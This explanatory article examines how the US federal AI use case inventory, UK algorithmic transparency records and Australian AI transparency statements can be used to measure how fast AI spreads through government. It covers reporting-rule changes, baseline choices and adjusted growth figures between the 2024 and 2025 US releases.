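# Government AI registers as data on how fast AI spreads

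## What government AI registers record and what diffusion means

A government AI register is an official public record of the artificial intelligence that public bodies use. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched some of the first in 2020 (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026, *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*), and national governments followed. Three national registers are of particular interest for measuring how fast AI spreads: the US federal AI use case inventory, the UK's algorithmic transparency records and Australia's AI transparency statements. They differ in nearly every respect, including what they count.

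The US inventory counts use cases. A use case is one purpose for which an agency develops, buys or uses AI, however many people use it. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the instructions, most recently in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), and agencies publish the results once a year. Each row is an entry, and each year's published inventory is a release.

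The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires UK central government bodies to publish one record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or that members of the public deal with directly.

Australia's public documents describe each agency's approach to AI and do not count systems. Each agency writes one statement, following the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements*, and puts it on its own website. The Digital Transformation Agency links to the statements from a central page, *Australian Government AI transparency statements*, but does not check what they contain.

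| | US inventory | UK records | Australian statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | OMB guidance | *ATRS Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* | Digital Transformation Agency standard |
| Unit | Use case | Algorithmic tool | Whole agency |
| Who must report | Federal agencies except the Department of Defense and the intelligence community | Ministerial and non-ministerial departments; arm's-length bodies that serve or deal with the public | Non-corporate Commonwealth entities (bodies legally part of the government) |
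| Main exclusions | National security systems; most basic and applied research; everyday commercial tools, which go into a separate list by agency | Internal tools with no significant effect on decisions about the public, such as staff chatbots | Defence, intelligence and corporate Commonwealth entities, which may publish voluntarily |
| Frequency | Yearly | No yearly round; teams add and update records | Review at least once a year |
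| Lifecycle stages | Pre-deployment, pilot, deployed, retired | A phase field; the duty starts at beta or pilot | None |
| Old versions | OMB keeps a file for each release; agencies may revise their own copies | An update changes the published record | Each statement shows its last update; the central list links to current statements only |

Measuring change requires old versions of a register. The Environmental Protection Agency first released its 2025 inventory in February 2026, but the spreadsheet now on its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) page dates from May, so two analysts can have different data under the same name. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* is more helpful because it keeps both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. In Australia, outsiders archive agencies' AI transparency statements. ANU Cybernetics' *Artificial intelligence transparency statement*,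 a page from a tracker at the Australian National University, logged six changes to one department's statement between November 2025 and May 2026.

### Why forecasters want these records

Governments built all three registers for accountability, not to produce a time series. The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* describes the UK aim as clear information about how and why public bodies use algorithmic tools. The Digital Transformation Agency wants its statements to build public trust. US agencies must share their inventories with one another and with the public, according to the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*.

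Forecasters still want these records because they are public, name specific systems and agencies, and are updated repeatedly. Few other sources on AI adoption have all three properties. The names let an analyst compare an entry with a contract, a budget line or a news story, which an anonymous survey does not allow. Because the Department of Justice reported in both 2024 and 2025, a reader can also see which of its entries disappeared in between.

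Accountability rules require a record when a use of AI has serious enough consequences, not when it is widespread, so they are poorly suited to measuring diffusion. A UK department must publish a record if it uses a model to score benefit claims, but not if its civil servants use Microsoft Copilot to summarise their meetings. OMB likewise lets US agencies report twenty common tasks collectively, including drafting documents and generating code, because it considers listing every instance of commercial AI impracticable. These rules are sensible for accountability, but they leave the most widespread kind of government AI the least documented.

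### Diffusion and its measures

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of possible users over time. Plot the number of adopters against time and the curve usually looks like a stretched S. A few users start early, the middle of the population follows in a rush, and growth flattens as the supply of non-users runs out. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

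Here N is the number of adopters at time t, K is the ceiling, r sets the speed, and t₀ is the moment when half the eventual adopters have joined. The proportional growth rate is r × (1 − N/K), so it falls from 90% of its initial value when adoption is at a tenth of the ceiling to 10% at nine tenths. Falling percentage growth can therefore mean that a technology has reached nearly all its eventual adopters, rather than that it has failed. Forecasters can learn little about K from early data, because curves with very different ceilings look alike while N is small.

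Large US agencies began reporting AI use cases before small ones. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 21 agencies submitted use cases in 2023: 13 large, eight midsize and no small ones. By 2025 there were 41, still with 13 large agencies but now with 17 midsize and 11 small ones. These are dates of reporting, so a small agency that first appears in 2025 may have been using AI for years.

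Counting agencies measures breadth, meaning how many organisations or tasks use AI at all. Depth is how much they use it, and the two can differ widely. Das and colleagues found that 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot in the separate US file on commercial AI, but an agency with fifty licences and an agency with fifty thousand would each count once. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports a remark that gives a better hint of depth. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the CFO Act agencies (the major departments and agencies covered by a 1990 financial management law) had each deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. This figure still measures access, not how many of those employees use the chatbot. The Energy Department gives slightly more detail than most agencies, because its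 commercial file, available from the *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*, includes estimated licence counts.

Each entry records one purpose for AI, so the number of entries per agency measures breadth across tasks, not depth of use. In 2025 large agencies averaged 211 entries, midsize ones 48 and small ones five, according to Brookings, but an agency with five entries could still use AI all day for one of them.

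The stock of AI uses is the number in operation on a given date, while flows are the uses that start or stop over a period. A US release mixes the two, because OMB has agencies list a discontinued use once more, as "retired", in the inventory after the last year it operated. If an agency has 100 live uses and no retired ones in its first release, then starts 30 and stops 10 over the next year, its stock grows by 20%, to 120. But its second release has 130 rows, so counting every row would give growth of 30%.

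The US government's 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, far more than the number of AI systems it has at work, even if agencies reported honestly and completely. FedScoop put the retired share at roughly 9%, or about 325 entries. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the use cases for which agencies gave a stage were in pilot or pre-deployment. Some of the pre-deployment uses will never go into operation.

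### Four factors behind every total

Suppose the number of entries rises. Perhaps the government uses more AI. Perhaps the rules now cover more of it, or agencies report more of what the rules cover, or they have split one system into several rows. An identity keeps these apart:

**reported entries = real AI systems × share in scope × reporting rate × entries per system**

Scope means the rules that decide which AI an agency must enter, and the share in scope is the fraction of real systems that fall under them. The reporting rate is the fraction of in-scope systems that agencies in fact enter and publish. Entries per system is the average number of rows for each reported system; it falls below one where a single row covers several systems. The equation holds by definition. Write it out as

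systems × (in-scope systems ÷ systems) × (reported systems ÷ in-scope systems) × (entries ÷ reported systems)

and everything cancels except the entries. The one thing to watch is that "real AI systems" has to span the same lifecycle stages as the register. For the US that includes systems which an agency is still building or buying, and those it has just retired. A forecaster who cares only about working AI should apply the identity to deployed entries alone.

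Here is an example. Every number in it is invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real AI systems | 1,000 | 1,200 | +20% |
| Share in scope | 60% | 69% | +15% |
| Reporting rate | 60% | 69% | +15% |
| Entries per system | 1.00 | 1.07 | +7% |
| Reported entries | 360 | 611 | +70% |

The changes multiply: 1.20 × 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.07 = 1.698. (They are relative changes, so a 15% rise takes 60% to 69%, not to 75%.) Slightly wider rules, slightly better compliance and a little splitting turned growth of 20% into reported growth of about 70%. With no new AI, these three record-keeping factors would still have raised the total by about 42%.

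An analyst cannot tell from the total alone which explanation is right. A government that doubled its number of AI systems while its reporting rate fell by 15% would also show a rise of 70%, since 2.00 × 0.85 = 1.70. Register growth can therefore understate real growth as well as overstate it, though people tend to worry only about overstatement. To recover real growth, an analyst divides the reported rise by estimates of the other three factors, and the result is sensitive to those estimates. In the invented case, an analyst who thought the reporting rate had risen by 5% instead of 15% would estimate real growth at 31%.

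The actual US total rose by 69% between the 2024 and 2025 releases, from 2,133 entries to 3,611 in the files that Das and colleagues used. The invented total is deliberately similar, but the invented factors are not estimates of the real ones.

NASA listed 18 entries in 2024 and 425 in 2025. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the increase did not reflect a major change in strategy or use. She attributed it to changed reporting requirements and feedback on the 2024 submission, which had left out research and development uses. Her account suggests both a wider scope and a higher reporting rate. The identity treats these as separate factors, but an agency's explanation often will not distinguish between them.

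The Justice Department provides an example of splitting. Das and colleagues noticed that PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 release, once from the Federal Bureau of Prisons and once from the Office of Justice Programs. Conversely, a tool like Copilot that dozens of agencies use for everyday tasks may add nothing to the main total, because agencies can list those tasks in the commercial file. Changes over time in how uses are counted, whether from new rules or new readings of old ones, are called definitional drift.

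### How the three compare with registers elsewhere

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compiles 8,368 records from 17 national and transnational instruments covering 72 countries. The US inventory supplies 3,611 of these and the Dutch algorithm register 1,507, together about 61%. The US has 27 times as many records as the UK, which has 133, but this ratio does not measure relative AI use, because the US counts purposes, including those still in development, while the UK counts tools that affect the public. Australia contributes no national list because its library of use cases is open only to members.

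The mix of lifecycle stages varies just as much. Operational systems make up 91% of the Dutch records and 97.5% of Mexico's, whereas 44.6% of the US entries and 65.5% of Colombia's describe systems in development. Das and Guha conclude that registers are "not censuses" and that these distributions reflect disclosure arrangements rather than adoption. Their most striking evidence comes from two lists of UK records. The UK's own register had 133 and Public Sector Tech Watch, a European repository, had 135, but manual checking confirmed only six matches. The check surely missed some, since names and descriptions differ between the lists, but it is hard to believe that either list is close to complete.

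Compulsory records are unusual. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found AI in at least one area of government in 35 of 36 member countries, but only three of them (Australia, Canada and Estonia) had mandatory repositories of use cases. Ten more had voluntary ones. The survey answers cover 2023 and 2024, and the United States did not take part, so the count omits the largest register. A repository also need not be public. Australian agencies must now keep internal registers of the use cases their policy covers (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). They send these to that agency every six months, according to APS Academy, the public service's training body, while the public sees the agencies' statements instead.

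In the survey, 35 of 36 governments use AI, so that count can barely rise any further. Narrower measures leave more room to track growth. Between the 2023 and 2025 editions, which covered slightly different sets of countries, the share using AI in internal processes rose from 70% to 86%, while the share using it in policymaking rose from 33% to 36%. A register with named entries could track the spread of AI inside each government long after the number of countries using it stops rising.

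One count of AI use in the US federal government predates the registers. For *Government by Algorithm*, Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) searched the web for AI use at 142 federal agencies between January and August 2019. They started with about 300 bodies and excluded active military and intelligence organisations and any body with fewer than 400 employees. They also tried surveying officials, but concluded that searching the web agency by agency was the most reliable method. The search found 157 use cases at 64 agencies, or 45% of those examined. About 7% of the agencies accounted for 70% of the use cases.

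The 2019 census is a useful baseline but a bad first point for a trend line. Engstrom and colleagues counted only machine learning, and included uses that an agency had only considered. Agencies had no duty to report, so a system was counted only if it had left a public trace. The census also treated Customs and Border Protection as a separate agency, while the inventory files it under the Department of Homeland Security. This difference is how the number of agencies can fall from 64 in 2019 to 21 in 2023 without any agency giving up AI. A curve through 157, 710 (the 2023 release), 2,133 and 3,611 would resemble the steep part of an S-curve, but it would join two different kinds of count. The census does establish that nearly half of the larger civilian agencies were already planning, testing or using machine learning in 2019. AI was therefore already spreading through the federal government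 by the 2023 release, and a forecaster who treats that year as the start will get the speed wrong.

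## Reading the changing rules of the US inventory

Officials use OMB's instructions to decide what to enter in the US inventory, and the instructions have changed in almost every round. These changes caused some of the largest shifts in the data, so anyone comparing two releases needs to know the rules for each year.

### From executive order to statute

President Trump created the inventory with Executive Order 13960, which he signed on 3 December 2020. He ordered agencies to list their uses of AI, except for classified uses and research and development. Congress later wrote this requirement into law in the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023.

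President Biden expanded the inventory with Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and OMB followed with memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024. The Federation of American Scientists credits that memorandum with standardising the definition of AI and collecting information on possible harms. Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office, and OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 in April 2025. The inventory continued because the Act and Trump's 2020 order still required it. The Act gives some reason to expect that the series can be extended, since a president cannot revoke a statute.

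More agencies must now report, too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was exempt from the 2020 order because it is an independent regulatory agency, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) used a statutory definition of "agency" that includes such regulators, and OMB addressed M-25-21 to them by name. Some agencies that first submitted use cases after 2023 may have done so because they were newly required to.

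FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* reports that OMB circulated its guidance for the 2025 inventory, dated 27 June 2025, inside government without publishing it. Agencies were to publish their inventories by 2 December, but OMB moved the deadline to 28 January 2026 after a 43-day government shutdown. As of early December 2026, no guidance or inventory for 2026 appears to be public. Their absence means little, because new guidance could be circulating privately, as the last did, and agencies published their previous inventories only in January.

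### The 2025 guidance, clause by clause

OMB defines a use case as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to advance an agency's mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. The wording is the same as in 2024, so the definition did not cause drift between those two releases. But a "scenario" has no fixed size, so agencies can split one system into several entries. AI embedded in other software and AI built or sold by a contractor both count.

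OMB has kept to a definition of AI from a defence law for fiscal 2019. The 2024 guidance adds that software that only follows human-written rules does not qualify, but a system that learns from data can qualify however simple it is. Agencies have sometimes revised their classifications. The State Department, for example, withdrew 15 of its fiscal 2022 entries after deciding that they were not AI.

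**Lifecycle stages.** A use is in pre-deployment while an agency is developing or acquiring it, and in pilot while it runs as a limited test. It is deployed if the agency is actively authorising or using it, so a tool that an agency has approved but nobody uses can count as deployed.

Agencies have described stages differently in every round. For fiscal 2022 they chose between "planned" and three lengths of time in production. The Department of Veterans Affairs found that none of these fitted and wrote "FDA approved" instead. In 2023 agencies used their own words. In 2024 they had five options, which Das and colleagues fold into the four of 2025: "initiated" and "acquisition and/or development" become pre-deployment, "implementation and assessment" becomes pilot, and "operation and maintenance" becomes deployed. This is reasonable, though the categories don't match exactly. In 2024 OMB counted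 a use as planned once an agency had allocated funds or approved a formal plan, whereas the 2025 wording has no obvious place for a project that has a budget but no developers or contract yet.

**Retired uses.** In 2024 OMB required agencies to keep retired uses from earlier inventories and mark them as no longer in use, so retired entries would have accumulated with each release. In 2025 OMB allowed agencies to drop a retired use after listing it once more, but did not require it. Das and colleagues matched 26 uses that agencies had marked as retired in 2024, and 21 of them appeared as retired again in 2025.

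The "retired" label also covers projects that never went live. Of the 258 matched uses that agencies listed as retired in 2025, 128 had been in pre-deployment a year earlier and 80 had been deployed. About half of these retirements therefore look like abandoned projects rather than shutdowns of working AI.

As in 2024, the inventory excludes defence, intelligence and national security systems. In 2024, however, OMB required the Defense Department, and any agency that withheld uses, to publish aggregate figures about them. The only such figure the 2025 guidance requires is a count of withheld uses for which an agency has waived a risk-management rule. Analysts have therefore lost one of the few official indications of how much AI the public inventory leaves out.

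**Withholding.** An agency may leave a use out of the public file when releasing it would conflict with law or government-wide policy, such as when a freedom of information exemption applies. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. It may not withhold a use on the grounds that the public never deals with it, or to hide inefficiency or illegality, or to avoid embarrassment. The same rules applied in 2024, but OMB also required agencies to justify each withheld use that year. In 2025 it dropped that requirement and asks only whether the agency is withholding the use.

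OMB advises agencies that are unsure whether to include an entry to "err on the side of inclusion". The same advice appears in the 2024 guidance, so it cannot alone explain a rise in 2025. It could still contribute to one, because doubtful cases become more common as suppliers build AI into ordinary software. The guidance also allows agencies to remove earlier entries that no longer meet the criteria, without listing them as retired. An entry may therefore disappear between releases only because an agency reread the criteria, even if its use of the system hasn't changed.

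An agency with no AI must notify OMB and post a notice on its website. This helps measure breadth because it distinguishes agencies that have no AI from those that did not report.

### Research: NASA and the Energy Department

For fiscal 2022, NASA submitted 390 AI use cases to OMB and cleared 375 for release, more than any other agency in GAO's review. Its 2025 inventory has 425 entries, 13% more than the 375 released three years earlier. The increase looks far larger when measured from 2024, an unusual year in which NASA listed only 18.

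In between, NASA seems to have changed how it read the research exclusion. The inventory already excluded research and development in 2022, but GAO found that nine agencies, including NASA, had entered a total of 277 research uses, over a fifth of the 1,241 uses government-wide. The US Agency for International Development blamed a staff oversight, while the State Department had included research projects because it expected them to go into service. NASA's fall to 18 is what we would expect if the agency then began to apply the exclusion strictly. It may have applied it more strictly than GAO did, because NASA's count fell by more than the 277 research uses GAO found across all nine agencies.

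OMB then changed its rule on research between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. For 2024 it excluded all research and development, including work to "devise new applications using available knowledge". Agencies had to list a research use only if it significantly influenced decisions about individuals or had an approved agreement to move into operation. For 2025 OMB excluded only basic and applied research, and agencies had to list even that if it was meant to produce particular AI applications for their own use. If a NASA team was building image-analysis software for NASA, for example, the agency could leave it out under the 2024 wording but had to list it under the 2025 wording. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that most of the agency's AI systems are still in research or discovery phases, so changing a few words in this clause could easily add or remove hundreds of entries.

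This supports NASA's explanation that its reporting changed and its use of AI changed little, but it does not prove that its use changed little. NASA's register count went from 375 to 18 and back up to 425, which gives no usable trend. Its real use of AI could have doubled in those years without showing in the totals.

The Energy Department's count has also swung, but at different times. The department submitted 117 use cases for fiscal 2022, and GAO did not name it among the agencies that had wrongly included research. Its inventory grew in 2023, which the department attributed to clarification of what counted as research and development, then shrank in 2024. In 2025 it rose by 330% to 340 entries, which implies about 79 the year before. A department with many research laboratories is unlikely to have used less AI in 2024 than in 2023. The new research wording is the most likely cause of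 the 2025 jump, though some of that may be real growth.

Of the factors in the identity set out earlier, the share in scope probably changed the most at both agencies. It is sensible to calculate every government-wide figure with and without these agencies, especially as NASA alone supplied more than a quarter of the entries added between the 2024 and 2025 releases. Looking only at deployed entries also helps, because most research projects are at earlier stages. Neither step removes the problem entirely. The Departments of Commerce, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services and the Interior also had research uses in their 2022 inventories, and the new wording applies to them too.

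### Commercial products

The new research wording raised the 2025 total, but OMB's new treatment of commercial off-the-shelf AI lowered it. In 2024, an agency that used a bought chatbot to summarise reports listed that use as an entry, and OMB asked whether each entry matched one of 19 common commercial tasks. In 2025, OMB moved this question to a separate file, where each agency states once, for the whole organisation, whether it uses commercial AI for each of 20 tasks.

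Fourteen tasks are on both lists, and Das and colleagues found that the share of agencies reporting them rose for every one. For summarising long reports, it rose from 39.0% to 86.7%, or 39 of the 45 agencies in the 2025 file. Because the reporting rules changed, these figures do not establish that adoption doubled in a year. In 2024 an agency counted only if some office had thought its summarising tool worth an entry, whereas in 2025 the agency had to give a single answer. Das and colleagues think the rise reflects both growing use and the easier format, but the two files alone cannot show how much is due to each.

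An analyst can still roughly test how much of a rise comes from the format. The 2025 list includes some tasks for which AI was routine long before office chatbots, such as planning routes with map applications and unlocking phones by face recognition. Few agencies can have started using AI for these tasks in 2025, so wherever the 2024 list has the same task, most of the rise in its share must come from the format. That rise can serve as a benchmark for the newer tasks. If the share for route planning rose by 45 points, the similar rise for summaries would probably be almost no evidence of diffusion. If it rose by only five points, most of the rise for summaries would probably be real.

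The commercial file will also soon have little new adoption left to record. Of the 45 agencies, 37 already name Microsoft Copilot, so the file can only add the remaining eight.

A commercial tool can appear in either file. OMB allows agencies to report the 20 tasks collectively but does not require it, so an agency may still give a commercial tool its own entry. It must do so if the use is high-impact, so a product can move between files when an agency changes its assessment of the product's effects. FedScoop noted that only some agencies had published a separate commercial inventory. Anyone tracking a product should search for it in both files, because its disappearance from the main one does not necessarily mean that the agency stopped using it.

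### Questions that do not line up

The form that agencies fill in for each AI use has changed as much as the inventory's scope. Das and colleagues count 10 fields in the 2023 release, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. Eleven of the 62 were text boxes for explaining an answer of "other" or "no", so the drop from 62 to 36 overstates how much the questionnaire shrank. Only eight concepts appear in all three releases. Another 16 appear only in 2024 and 2025, and two appear only in 2023 and 2025.

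Forecasters cannot use the inventory to measure how fast generative AI is gaining on older kinds of AI, because the question about technique changed from year to year. In 2023 agencies named techniques in their own words, and 44.4% of entries had an answer. In 2024 OMB did not ask. In 2025 agencies chose from a fixed list that includes classical machine learning, generative AI, natural language processing, computer vision and agentic AI, and 99.3% of entries had an answer. An analyst could sort the 2023 descriptions into the 2025 categories, but more than half of the 2023 entries have no description. OMB also let agencies choose only one category in 2025, so a chatbot that is both generative AI and natural language processing gets one label, and different agencies may well pick different ones.

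Topic counts are also hard to compare across years. GAO sorted the fiscal 2022 entries itself and classed 626 of the 1,241 as science. OMB first asked agencies for a topic in the 2024 release, and the most common answer was "mission-enabling". The CIO Council's *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) explains this as internal agency support. OMB changed the options for 2025, and science came first, followed by administrative functions and IT. The apparent shift from science to office work and back within three years more likely reflects research entries leaving the inventory and returning, and OMB replacing one broad category with narrower ones, than a real change in federal AI. Many entries in 2025 also have no topic.

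Even when a question barely changes, a change in the share of blank answers can distort comparisons between years. Both years' forms asked who had developed the AI. The share of entries developed in-house rose from 31.8% to 34.1%, the share developed by contractors or vendors from 35.3% to 37.3%, and the share combining the two from 11.7% to 26.1%. All three could rise only because blank answers fell from about one in five to under 3%. Among entries with an answer, in-house development fell from about 40% to 35% and outside development from 45% to 38%, while combinations grew from 15% to 27%. Part of this shift may come from rewording, since OMB added purchase from a vendor to the options in 2025.

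Some of the questions OMB dropped would have helped forecasters. In 2024 it asked for the dates when a use was initiated, went into development, was implemented and was retired, so analysts could work out how long projects take. In 2025 it asked only when the use became operational or its pilot began. FedScoop noted that OMB had also stopped asking for contract identifiers and asked for the vendor's name instead. That makes it harder to trace a use to a particular purchase in spending records, because a vendor's name often matches dozens. For one year only, OMB asked how long projects had waited for developer tools and whether staff had a way to request computing power, which is the closest the inventory has come to measuring what slows adoption.

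The identifiers that should connect one release to the next are unreliable. In its 2025 guidance, OMB forbids agencies from reusing the identifier of a retired use but lets them delete the identifier column from their public files. The 2024 release has no identifiers, and 704 entries in the 2025 release lack one. Das and colleagues had to make every link between releases by matching title, description and bureau.

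They also compared answers only where OMB had required them for the same use in both years. Of 1,332 uses matched between 2024 and 2025, only 548 qualified for the question on who developed the AI, and 26 for the question on impact assessments. The restriction is worth the smaller sample because without it, an agency that no longer has to answer a question looks the same as one that still has to but has stopped. The table below uses their mapping of the fields to list the comparisons that an analyst of adoption can make.

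| Field | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, bureau and title | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three years, after standardising names |
| Description | One summary | Purpose and benefits; outputs | Problem; benefits; outputs | All three years, for matching uses and searching text |
| Identifier | Yes | No | Yes, with 704 missing | None |
| Lifecycle stage | Free text | Five options | Four options | 2024–2025 after grouping; 2023 only by hand-coding |
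| Dates | No | Four dates | Operational or pilot start date | 2024–2025 roughly, using the 2024 implementation date |
| Technique | Free text | No | Fixed list | 2023–2025 only by hand-coding, with most of 2023 missing |
| Topic | No | Fixed list plus "other" | Different fixed list | 2024–2025 only after regrouping |
| Who developed the AI | No | Yes | Yes, with new options | 2024–2025 with caution, leaving out blanks |
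| Contract or vendor | No | Contract number | Vendor name | None |
| Commercial tasks | No | 19 tasks, by entry | 20 tasks, by agency | 14 shared tasks, by agency, with a break in format |
| Risk label | No | Rights- or safety-impacting | High-impact | 2024–2025 with caution, because the criteria changed |
| Personal information, custom code, security authorisation | No | Yes | Yes | 2024–2025, for uses that had to answer in both years |
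| Link to source code | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three years, though the link was optional in 2025 |
| Impact assessment, monitoring and appeals | No | Yes | Yes, reworded | 2024–2025, for very few uses |
| Waiting times and computing resources | No | Yes | No | None |
| Operator training and fail-safes | No | No | Yes | None yet |

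## Calculating growth from the US inventory

Between the 2024 and 2025 releases, the US inventory grew by 105%, 69%, 51% or 40%, depending only on which entries an analyst compares. All four figures come from OMB's public files. None of them yet separates working AI from planned AI, or new uses from older ones that agencies had not previously listed.

### Choosing the baseline

OMB took its first count for 2024 on 17 December 2024, a day after the agencies' deadline. The *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) then had 1,757 use cases from 37 agencies. By 23 January 2025 it had 2,133 from 41, because several agencies had missed the deadline, as FedScoop reported. The late entries came from the Departments of Justice (240), Transportation (66) and Education (54) and the National Credit Union Administration (16), and they account for the entire increase of 376.

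The 2025 total of 3,611 is 105% above the December count and 69% above the January count. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) both give 105%, while Brookings gives 69%. The 69% figure is correct. The December count includes no Justice Department entries, so the 105% figure counts all 314 of the department's 2025 entries as growth, when the department's inventory actually grew by 31%.

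Some outlets have confused the two baselines. CDO Magazine (2026) called 3,611 "more than double" 2,133, which would require more than 4,266 entries. *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (Smith, 2026) makes the same error.

The choice of baseline also affects measured growth for the previous year. FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024) compared the December count with the 710 entries in the 2023 release and found that the total had more than doubled. With the late agencies included, it had tripled. Over two years the inventory grew fivefold, from 710 to 3,611. But GAO counted 1,241 uses for fiscal 2022, so a series that starts with that figure begins with a 43% fall. GAO's count included some uses that agencies had not cleared for publication, but the early totals are still too unstable to support a growth rate.

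Economic statisticians handle revisions by recording the date of every version they use, and the same practice would be useful here. The consolidated 2025 file dates from 14 April 2026, nearly four months after agencies had to submit their entries to OMB, so it is more like the revised 2024 file than the first one. The 2025 file also seems to have stopped changing, since AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally rebuilt from OMB's file in August 2026, still has 3,611 entries.

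However, agencies have kept editing their own copies. The Department of Homeland Security retired four uses in a July 2026 update, according to Das and colleagues. The Justice Department's own list had 315 entries when FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* described it, compared with 314 in OMB's file. These differences are small, but an analyst who takes one year's data from OMB and the other's from agency websites can mistake them for change between the two years.

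Sources also disagree about how many agencies reported in 2025, with Government Executive giving 56 and Brookings 41. Both are probably right, because 41 agencies have at least one entry in the main file, while 56 appears to include every agency that submitted anything. The US International Trade Commission would be one of the other 15. According to its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), it found only commercial AI products to report, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, so it completed the commercial list and has no individual entries. The 56 may also include agencies that told OMB they use no AI.

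In 2024, all 41 agencies that submitted an inventory had at least one entry. The fair comparison is with the 41 agencies that had at least one entry in 2025, which shows no growth in the number of agencies. Smith and CDO Magazine instead compare 41 with 56. Brookings found that nine agencies reported uses for the first time in 2025, so at least nine of the agencies in the 2024 file must have dropped out.

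### Removing known rule changes

FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, whether the 2025 rise came from better reporting or from new uses. "It's probably both and also NASA," she replied. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because of how it reported research. Excluding NASA from both years lowers growth from 69% to 51%. The Energy Department's count rose from 79 to 340, and excluding both agencies lowers growth to 40%.

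| Comparison | Earlier total | 2025 total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2024 count | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105.5% |
| Revised 2024 count | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69.3% |
| Revised, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 50.6% |
| Revised, without NASA and Energy | 2,036 | 2,846 | 39.8% |
| 2023 release | 710 | 3,611 | 408.6% |

Real growth could be below 40% because the wider research wording also applied to other departments, whose extra entries are still in the total. It could also be above 40% because OMB let agencies move everyday commercial tools into a separate file in 2025, which took entries out of the main one.

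An analyst can partly correct for the commercial change. Agencies marked the entries in the 2024 file that matched a listed commercial task, so those are easy to drop. The 2025 file has no such mark, so someone has to read the entries and remove the equivalent ones by hand. This is necessary because agencies did not move everything. Government Executive found 102 entries in the 2025 inventory that use some version of Copilot.

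How to treat closed agencies depends on the question. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had 137 entries in 2024, and the Trump administration dismantled it the following year. Those entries belong in the baseline when measuring the government's total use of AI, since the loss is real, but not when measuring growth inside agencies that still exist. With both USAID and NASA excluded, growth could be as high as 61%, from 1,978 entries to 3,186.

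### Separating working AI from plans

AI Analytics counts 1,479 entries in pre-deployment, 440 in pilot, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired in the 2025 file, which leaves 338 of the 3,611 entries with no usable stage. Pre-deployment uses and pilots make up 59% of the entries with a known stage, or 65% if retired uses are also excluded. Only 29% of all entries describe AI that an agency says it has deployed.

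The inventory lists 1,480 uses as deployed or in pilot. Several outlets reported more than 1,800, and Global Government Forum gave the exact figure as 1,818. The difference of 338 is exactly the number of entries without a stage, so the higher figure seems to come from subtracting the pre-deployment and retired entries from the total and assuming that the rest were running. Some of the 338 probably are, but 1,818 is an upper limit on the number of deployed and pilot uses.

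Treating every entry on an agency's list as active is a bigger mistake. Government Executive and Global Government Forum both described all 447 entries from the Department of Health and Human Services as active, but CDO Magazine put the number deployed or in pilot at about 255. According to FedAgent, 188 of the Justice Department's 315 entries were active.

The count of deployed entries is the best series in the inventory for forecasting, because these entries are closest to actual use and include little research. Pilots belong in a separate series, because adding them to deployed entries would count a limited test with a few dozen users the same as a finished system.

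### Which agencies account for the growth

A few large agencies supply most of the entries, with 69% in 2024 and 76% in 2025. Brookings classes agencies with more than 15,000 employees as large, those with 1,000 to 14,999 as midsize, and those with fewer than 1,000 as small. Between 2024 and 2025, the average large agency went from 114 entries to 211, the average midsize agency from 32 to 48, and the average small agency from four to five. The 11 small agencies together had 60 entries in 2025, about 2% of the total.

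The eight agencies below added 1,259 entries, or 85% of the whole increase.

| Agency | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 447 | +65% |
| NASA | 18 | 425 | +2,261% |
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 367 | +60% |
| Energy | 79 | 340 | +330% |
| Justice | 240 | 314 | +31% |
| Homeland Security | 183 | 238 | +30% |
| Agriculture | 89 | 162 | +82% |
| Treasury | 54 | 129 | +139% |

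Most of the apparent increase in large agencies' share of the inventory comes from NASA and the Energy Department, the two agencies with the clearest reporting changes. Without them, the share goes from about 68% to about 70%. This weakens the evidence for Brookings's conclusion that large agencies are scaling up AI more aggressively than small ones.

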